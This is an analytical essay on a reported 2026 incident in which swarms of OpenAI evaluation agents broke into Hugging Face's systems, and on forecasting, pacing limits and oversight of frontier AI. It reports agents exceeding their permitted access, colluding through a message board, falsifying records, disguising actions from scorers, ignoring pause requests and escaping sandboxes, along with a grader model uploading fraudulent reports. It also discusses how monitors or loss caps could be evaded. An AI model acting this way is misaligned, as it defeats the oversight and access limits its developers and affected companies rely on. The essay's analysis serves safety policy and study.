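| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face's servers and a Modal customer's application | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| OpenAI | 18 June | Australian health-spending statistics and some non-public files | OpenAI notified Australia about three months later |
| OpenAI | June | 24 years of hospital-bed data on a government website | OpenAI disclosed it in October |
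| Google | May | Three companies' systems | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Anthropic | Before 30 July | Three companies' systems | Anthropic disclosed it |

These cases don't all have the same cause. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026) links Gemini's intrusions to a mix-up over a web domain, so Gemini may have mistaken real companies for its assigned targets. That would be mainly the testers' error. Irregular was also involved in hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, so some of the similarity between companies may come from a shared contractor. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that they were going beyond their task.

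The legal consequences are still unclear. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Australia has opened a forensic investigation and criticised OpenAI's delay in notifying it. Prosecutors may struggle to apply hacking laws, which usually require that a person meant to gain access without permission.

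The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it could count as a critical safety incident under California law only through the clause on deceiving a developer. OpenAI's ratings are stricter in this respect. The company marked the download of hospital-bed data as critical, although that case would fall far below the law's thresholds for deaths or damage.

### What had changed since the harmless failures

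Models have cheated for years without hurting anyone. About a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it pursued a score instead of the result its developers wanted. It did no harm because it couldn't affect anything outside the game.

In a more recent case, METR was testing agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked one to design a system for solving tasks in the programming language Rust. besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that the agent instead copied 17 C++ projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and packaged the result, which raised its score tenfold. This agent could reach the internet but apparently used the access only to copy code, and the damage was a misleading test score.

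Greater ability is the clearest difference in the Hugging Face case. The customer or developer normally decides what an agent can access, but these agents were capable enough to gain access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. Access and ability can therefore no longer be treated as separate conditions. As agents get better at gaining access they weren't given, a developer's list of what they are allowed to access becomes less useful for judging the harm they could do.

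The number of agents also mattered, because one agent's discovery could help all the others. Suppose 20,000 agents work separately, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. There is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, but on average only two do. If those two can tell the others how, hundreds may follow. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

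The attack also lasted for days, and the agents that carried it out used an unusually large amount of reasoning. But a smaller breach doesn't require a long attack or a large group. In each of Forlini's accounts of the hospital-bed data and the cryptocurrency wallet, a single model had enough ability and access to get in without authorisation. The Hugging Face agents were able to spread through much of a company's infrastructure because there were many of them and they had time.

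### How much forecasters and testers had anticipated

Evaluators already knew that agents often broke rules when their tasks were hard. METR's risk report, published before the attack, catalogued 44 incidents. A reader of that report could reasonably have expected more cheating, and perhaps some cheating outside the test environment. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

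Even experienced forecasters didn't expect the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five mistaken assumptions from before the investigation, about the number of agents, how they communicated, their goals, how readily they helped one another and how hard they tried to falsify their records. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case involved a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file.

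The usual capability measures would not have helped much. Time horizons and index scores are based on a model's results on separate tasks, so they do not measure what many copies can achieve together. OpenAI's cyberattack evaluation was meant to show which safeguards a model would need after release, but the harm occurred during the evaluation, when the agents had fewer safeguards than customers' agents do. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, so a safety check just before release would have come too late or not happened at all.

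The best evidence was in OpenAI's training records, but the company measured the relevant trends only after the attack. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. A forecaster who knew about those two trends and the reports from late May could have given a useful warning.

### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the attack to argue for slower development. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment (acting against what its developers want) could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked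 computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For this warning to be right, several things have to be true:

- Limited ability, and not some other restraint, kept the damage in July small.
- Models' abilities will grow enough within a year to remove that limit.
- Misalignment will not decline much in the meantime.
- Safeguards will not improve enough to compensate.

Amodei also says the problem is not confined to OpenAI, and the Anthropic and Google cases support this. They are weaker evidence that other companies' models are equally misaligned, because Amodei describes the other incidents as less severe, and the Gemini case may have been largely a testing mistake.

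The evidence on what limited the damage is mixed, but the agents' narrow goals and limited running time also restrained them. By 12 July they had administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, along with credentials for its databases and code. They could probably have done far more damage with their existing abilities, but they were looking for information about a scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack slowed partly because many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the researchers had identified.

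This partly undermines Amodei's argument, because a more capable swarm whose only goal is to pass a test has no obvious reason to take over the internet. But the agents' goals were not that narrow. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Control of many computers would be useful for almost any goal, so a swarm might seek it without aiming to do damage.

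Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, gives a less alarming interpretation in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He says the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked, though by cheating. He said this the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, before any outsider had published the details. The later findings fit part of his description, since the agents were trying to pass their test. They fit the claim of obedience less well, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and many joined the attack after recognising that it was wrong.

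Amodei's expectation that abilities will grow is better supported. At their recent pace, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before also supports his concern about AI speeding up AI research. But nobody has shown what time horizon or level of hacking skill it would take to control much of the internet, so we can't use these growth rates to predict when a model could do it. Defenders will have better models too, and Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the attack.

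The warning is also hard to score, because Amodei says a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, and a year without one would not show that he was wrong. A better question would be whether, by the end of September 2027, agents acting without human direction will have hijacked at least a million computers belonging to other people. A forecaster could agree that a swarm could be capable of a takeover and still give this a low probability, because it also requires a swarm to escape, try to hijack the computers and avoid being stopped.

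Cotra made a similar forecast about a company's own systems. In late August 2026, Cotra expected that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company, and thought this could eventually lead to a takeover of the company and then of much more. Cotra studied the transcripts of the July attack and is well placed to judge it. But the later steps depend on future models and on how much work companies hand over to them, and the transcripts can't show either.

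Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason not to rely on Amodei's judgment alone, though OpenAI and the outside investigators also call the attack a warning shot. Amodei doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues that developers can build AI safely and that a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

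### Whether better supervision would be enough

OpenAI's investigation is good evidence that closer supervision would have prevented the July attack. The company had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation.

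The claim about the current monitoring software should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this attack, and it may do worse on an attack that looks different. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the staff who saw the one on 27 June let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents took about two days to get from their first working credentials to control of several Hugging Face clusters, so a 30-minute limit would leave plenty of time to stop them if the alert came early.

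Growing use could also cancel out a hundredfold improvement. In the earlier example, such an improvement would reduce each agent's chance of finding a way out to one in a million, and the chance that any of the 20,000 agents succeeds to 2%. With two million agents, that chance would be back to 86%. If the number of agents doubled every month, roughly the rate at which OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently grown, it would go from 20,000 to two million in less than seven months.

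Agents may also learn to deceive their supervisors. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised. These actions were small tests intended to fool the automated scorer, and the agents showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring software reads. But a future swarm might also try to fool the monitoring software or human supervisors. Adding more AI supervisors may not solve the problem, because in October an OpenAI model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports.

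In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, a simple step that should help a great deal. The block protects outsiders from agents in testing as long as it holds, but it can't protect them from the agents customers use, since many of those need the internet to do their jobs.

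### What unreliable agents can still do

Today's agents make many mistakes, so a misbehaving model might fail before it does serious harm. The Hugging Face agents were unreliable. They misunderstood how the test was scored, interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Three of the four attempts on government and university data also seem to have failed.

But unreliability is much less of an obstacle when an agent can try again. If a break-in takes ten steps and an agent has a 70% chance of completing each one, it will complete all ten only 2.8% of the time. If 100 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. Agents that share their progress can do even better, because one agent can start where another got stuck.

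Mistakes are a bigger problem for agents that have to stay hidden, because a single mistake may expose them. A group of agents with a 99% chance of avoiding detection each day has a 16% chance of lasting 180 days. Poor reliability is therefore a weak reason to doubt that there will be more break-ins, but a stronger reason to doubt that agents could keep up the lasting hidden presence that Cotra describes. That reason becomes weaker as models improve, or if defenders fail to react to what they detect, as happened in June.

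### Whether severe misbehaviour is becoming rarer

Anthropic's recent results are the best evidence that developers can reduce this kind of misbehaviour. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI model's code, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to the Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3%.

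An almost 13-fold reduction is substantial, and it contradicts the assumption that misalignment will stay the same while abilities grow. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But the test measures how often a model exploits an opening the testers left, so 3.1% is not the rate at which it would break out of a well-built sandbox. The test also counts reading a stray file the same as using a stolen password, so the percentage can't show whether the most harmful cases declined as much as the rest, a concern Scheurer and colleagues share.

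Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an extreme case, if the model recognised 90% of the scenarios as tests and always behaved well in those, its overall rate of 3.1% would imply a rate of 31% in the other 10%, which is not far below Mythos 5's overall rate. There is no evidence that the effect is nearly this large, but the 3.1% figure alone doesn't rule it out.

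OpenAI's list of 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, can also give the false impression that misbehaviour then declined. In October, OpenAI added four June cases to the list, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. With similar delays of two or three months, it may not yet have found many of the autumn's incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes outside research suggesting that OpenAI agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September.

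The Hugging Face records are also relevant to the dispute over whether models that behave well most of the time carry most of the risk. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of the total. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the peak of the attack quickly joined in. The same models could therefore look safe in most runs and misbehave almost every time in one unusual situation.

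This supports RohanS's side of the dispute. It doesn't refute Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worries more about AIs with consistent goals of their own, because the July attack was far from an existential threat. But the agents did adopt goals from one another, and the group kept pursuing them after individual agents had finished. To find out how likely this is to recur, evaluators would need to test groups of agents on impossible tasks, with some agents urging the others to break the rules.

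## Turning a forecast into a limit on development or release

After forecasting a model's abilities and estimating the harm they could do, a developer must decide when to hold back. It has to choose an ability it will not build or release without stronger safeguards, a test for that ability, and how close a model can get to it before the developer starts acting.

### From a harm to a test

Developers usually start with an outcome they consider intolerable and work backwards. For a deliberately caused epidemic, they ask biosecurity experts which steps an attacker would have to complete and where most people with little training would fail. If those people would fail for lack of practical laboratory skill, a model that could coach a beginner through failed experiments would remove the main obstacle, so developers set the threshold at that ability.

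One suitable test is the Frontier Model Forum's threat simulation, which compares novices who have a model's help with novices who don't. Suppose 3 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has risen fourfold, but with groups this small the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 13. The developer also needs to decide in advance how large an increase crosses the threshold, because otherwise it can explain away almost any result.

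Because such simulations are expensive, developers try cheaper tests first. A model that fails an easy set of laboratory questions almost certainly can't coach a beginner, so the failure puts an upper bound on the risk. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releases partly by such bounds, and warns that models may soon pass every test that could provide one. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Models will take longer to master these, but failing to solve a problem that no human expert has solved is little evidence that a model is safe. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer has to run the simulation or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

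### Three thresholds in use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company is rewriting, has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help people with only basic relevant training to make a known threat. OpenAI may finish training such a model but must not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

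A model reaches one threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework if it can help attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. The framework then calls for stronger protection of the model's weights and, before general release, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also sets an alert level below the threshold. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level but not the threshold, and that the company would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

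Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because a company can cross it without any single model doing so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

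On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision. The filing doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR had to leave forecasts for future models out of its own published assessment.

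Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and carry out systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic's policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but the company says it can't commit to taking them alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy on the speed of research.

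Thresholds also change. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. A forecast that a model will cross a threshold therefore needs to specify the policy version.

### How large the safety buffer has to be

Suppose a developer tests its best model every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards that a threshold requires. If the model tests below the threshold today and the developer waits until the next test to start building, the safeguards won't be ready for nine months. The developer must therefore start now if a model could cross the threshold within that time.

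If the time horizon doubles every d months, the buffer is:

buffer = 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) / d)

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, nine months is 2.5 doublings, so the developer must act when the threshold is about 5.7 times the measured horizon. At a doubling time of seven months, that factor is 2.4. If the measured horizon may be only half the model's true horizon because of weak elicitation, both factors double.

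The table applies these buffers to an example threshold of one working month, or 167 hours. No company has set this threshold.

| Doubling time | Buffer | Start work at | Buffer if elicitation hides a factor of two | Start work at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.7 | 30 hours | 11.3 | 15 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 68 hours | 4.9 | 34 hours |

The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. Even with perfect elicitation, the developer should have started in early October at the faster rate, but it could wait until about May 2027 at the slower rate. Using the wrong one of these two doubling times would therefore shift the starting date by about seven months.

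Measurement error can matter as much as growth. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. To allow for both an error that large and nine months of growth at the faster rate, a developer would need a 31-fold buffer. It would have had to start work when models reached 5.4 hours, which the best model had roughly done by November 2025. A buffer that wide triggers so early that it hardly helps the developer choose a date, and better tests would be more useful than an even wider buffer.

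Preparing safeguards in advance reduces the buffer more than frequent testing does. At the faster rate, testing monthly with the same six months of preparation reduces the buffer from 5.7 to 3.8. Testing every three months with safeguards ready to switch on reduces it from 5.7 to 1.8.

Companies have promised different testing intervals. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.2 months and a sixfold increase takes 9.3 months. At that rate, if Anthropic had tested only at fourfold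 increases, its buffer would have left about two months to build safeguards in the worst case. The three-month rule raised that to about six months.

Later promises have been looser. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, called for a risk report every three to six months. Six months between tests plus six months of preparation gives a buffer of 10 at the faster rate. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no fixed interval and ties its tests mainly to new models and deployments. Anthropic has tested more often than its policy requires, because it has released a major model every month or two since June 2026 and tested each one.

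Tests done before a model's release can still come too late for its internal use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay on measuring capabilities, reports that an internal model from September scored 181.8 on Anthropic's index. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4, while the best internal model had reached 186.3 by November. A threshold on AI research matters most inside the company, so the buffer should be based on the date staff start using a model.

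### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts. The usual formula multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six, so a model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion training tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just under the 10²⁶ at which the California and New York laws begin to apply, but above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models.

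None of these laws prohibits training a model above the compute threshold. The thresholds determine which developers must assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. They are a simple first filter, since most small developers can tell at once that they are exempt. But as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If training efficiency doubles every five to ten months, a developer will be able to match today's 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations in 17 to 33 months.

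Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so those models can't have passed 10²⁶ in a later stage of training. Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. However, a commenter on backslashN's post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

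Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argues that a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss highly capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much they speed up research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his claim that this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim needs support because McCandlish also says Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use.

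Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. The change would bring more current models under the law, but at the rates above it would delay the same problem by only 17 to 33 months. The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it.

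The disclosure also makes international agreements harder to enforce. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 such chips, and one of 10²⁵ needs about 2,900. Inspectors would have a much harder time finding the smaller cluster. backslashN worries that dangerous training may soon be possible, or already is, on computers too small for proposed agreements to monitor.

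### Pachocki's common limits

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, instead proposed a limit based on pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be or whether current tests would detect them. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and current alignment audits to work less well. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of using software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

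The proposal doesn't set the first limit at 0.68, 0.70 or any other value. Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees quickly said it wasn't meant as a specific rule. Pachocki has since been more emphatic. He told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

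OpenAI could reach the window soon. Its best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate since February 2026, about 0.156 a year, the loss would fall to 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. At the four-year average of 0.047 a year, it would reach 0.70 in the summer of 2027 and 0.68 around the end of the year. At the faster rate, developers that need six months to agree on a milestone and build a new kind of monitor are already late, because the loss would reach 0.68 within four months.

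Loss has advantages as a basis for a limit. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, earlier than most tests of ability, and it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. But that link was visible only afterwards, and it doesn't show what will happen at 0.70.

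### The objections, and how much they matter

The most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining loss does not restrict reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. 机器之心 gives a similar example from Anthropic, in which three successive Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

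Ivanov infers from the trend among open-weight models of equal loss that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval for the remaining speed of 35% to 75%. At half speed, time horizons would grow about threefold in a year instead of eightfold, using the earlier conversion from index scores. The slowdown could be smaller at the leading companies, because they would respond to a cap by putting more effort into everything it didn't cover.

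Kaplan thinks this shift could make matters worse. Developers would train smaller base models and apply very intense reinforcement learning, which can reward misbehaviour when a task is badly designed. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and some recent alignment incidents involved faulty ones. As evidence that strong pretraining helps, Kaplan reports misbehaviour scores (lower is better) for four models that had similar later training. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

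This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 also recognised tests most often, which might explain its good score. The comparison also omits the case that worries Kaplan, a small model whose developer has used extra reinforcement learning to make it as capable as a large one. Better pretraining carries a risk too. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitoring software less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, but nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

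Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, agree that a cap on loss is incomplete and think reinforcement learning on existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But they would respond by adding other limits rather than rejecting this one. Their reply works only if the first limit makes later ones easier to agree on. If companies adopted the cap and then resisted further limits because they had already accepted one, Kaplan's concern would be stronger than their reply.

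Developers could also make the loss look worse than it is. Suppose a base model has a true loss of 0.66, and its developer shifts 5% of the model's probability from plausible next tokens to nonsense. The measured loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.71. The model now appears above the window, and the developer can reverse the change before using it. At the recent pace, this hides about four months of progress.

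An auditor could catch this method with a short additional training run. A developer could raise the loss less obviously by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training partly for something other than next-token prediction, and might have honest reasons for doing either. Kaplan points out that customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it, whereas lowering a model's score on a broad capability index means making a worse product or lying. However, a developer could also fake a low index score by having the model fail tests on purpose. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice flagrant cheating and think the rules could be improved over time.

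Comparing companies is a more manageable problem. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers its models' loss per token. Without a correction, its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Each company also tests its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared dataset. Using that dataset with a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer would remove most of the difficulty, though developers would have to keep the text out of their training data.

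The last objection is that better methods would accumulate unused. If a cap lasts a year while training efficiency keeps doubling every five months, a company that then drops the cap can use a roughly fivefold improvement at once. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues consider this buildup a major weakness, but note that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves something unused, whether methods, chips or finished models. A delay followed by a rapid catch-up can still be worthwhile, but much of its value depends on people using the time to develop safeguards, and the sudden jump gives testers less warning than steady progress would.

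### Other ways to set the pace

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed of progress that institutions can cope with, from a pause, which stops progress and may leave the world in a worse position when it resumes. Leicht complains that nobody has settled how to set that speed.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. This combination covers what a loss cap misses, but it is harder to turn into a single stopping point because the measures can conflict and someone has to decide how much weight to give each one.

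Amodei proposes a legal waiting period before a developer can use a finished frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days and says that Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14 days. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. At a 3.6-month doubling time, horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and 77% in 90. The 14-day wait is long enough for a round of tests but much too short to build the safeguards in the earlier example.

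Larsen and colleagues prefer limits on the research itself, such as moving computing power away from capabilities work, and would add a limit on new pretraining methods to Pachocki's proposal. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, likewise ranks caps on computing power first and delays in deployment second. These limits would slow the accumulation of better methods, but inspectors would need to know how each company uses its chips, not just how many it has.

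### Acting too early or too late

Suppose that delaying a model's release by six months to add safeguards costs its developer $5 billion, and that releasing it without them carries some chance of a $500 billion disaster. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if that chance is above 1%. This calculation is rarely decisive, because nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. It also ignores that the harm, unlike most delays, may be permanent.

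The developer's incentives differ from society's. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, it has a financial reason to delay only when the chance of that damage is above 10%. This is one reason to keep companies liable for harm, and Amodei wants any federal safety law to leave existing liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds the value of everything it owns.

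Acting early also has drawbacks. Patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could help find, and a cautious company may lose its lead to a less cautious one. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A limit shared by several companies reduces this competitive disadvantage, which is a strong argument for common limits even if the first version is crude.

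The cost of acting early also depends on the action. If preparing safeguards early costs $50 million, it is worthwhile even if it prevents a one-in-10,000 chance of the same disaster. A developer can therefore use a wide buffer for cheap steps and a narrow one for expensive steps. With the one-month threshold and a 3.6-month doubling time, it would start building safeguards at 30 hours. If they still weren't ready when a model tested at 94 hours, it would stop training stronger models, because they might pass the threshold before the next test three months later.

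Acting too late seems to have been the more common mistake so far. OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists years before most experts expected any model to, and Anthropic recognised at least one acceleration only in hindsight. But companies have rarely held back for long, so there have been few chances to observe the opposite mistake of acting too early.

### Who would verify a limit

Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether a company has complied. A company that measures its own loss on private code, chooses which runs to report and declares the milestone met would be policing itself. Larsen and colleagues' support depends partly on a reasonable third party judging compliance.

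Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are the most developed option. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to them, according to 机器之心. Anthropic wants its evaluators to verify safety practices and report incidents. They would also monitor how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators could measure loss on a text the company has never seen and check that no training run is missing from the list.

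Evaluators would also need the right to publish what they find. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether the company had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. This arrangement may be acceptable for a research report, but if a company crosses a limit, evaluators should at least be able to say so without the company's permission. They could do this without revealing how the model works.

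Evaluators who depend on a company's consent can lose their access, so a lasting limit probably needs a government that can require access and punish violations. Even a government would struggle to check whether Pachocki's milestone had been met, because a "successor" to current monitors could mean almost anything. Inspectors could check a more specific milestone, such as a new monitor catching 95% of the sabotage that outside testers have planted, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest work. Passing that test would not prove that the monitor works on a model trying to deceive it, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe. If so, companies that agree to a limit will probably either stay below it for a long time or cross it on weaker evidence than they had hoped.
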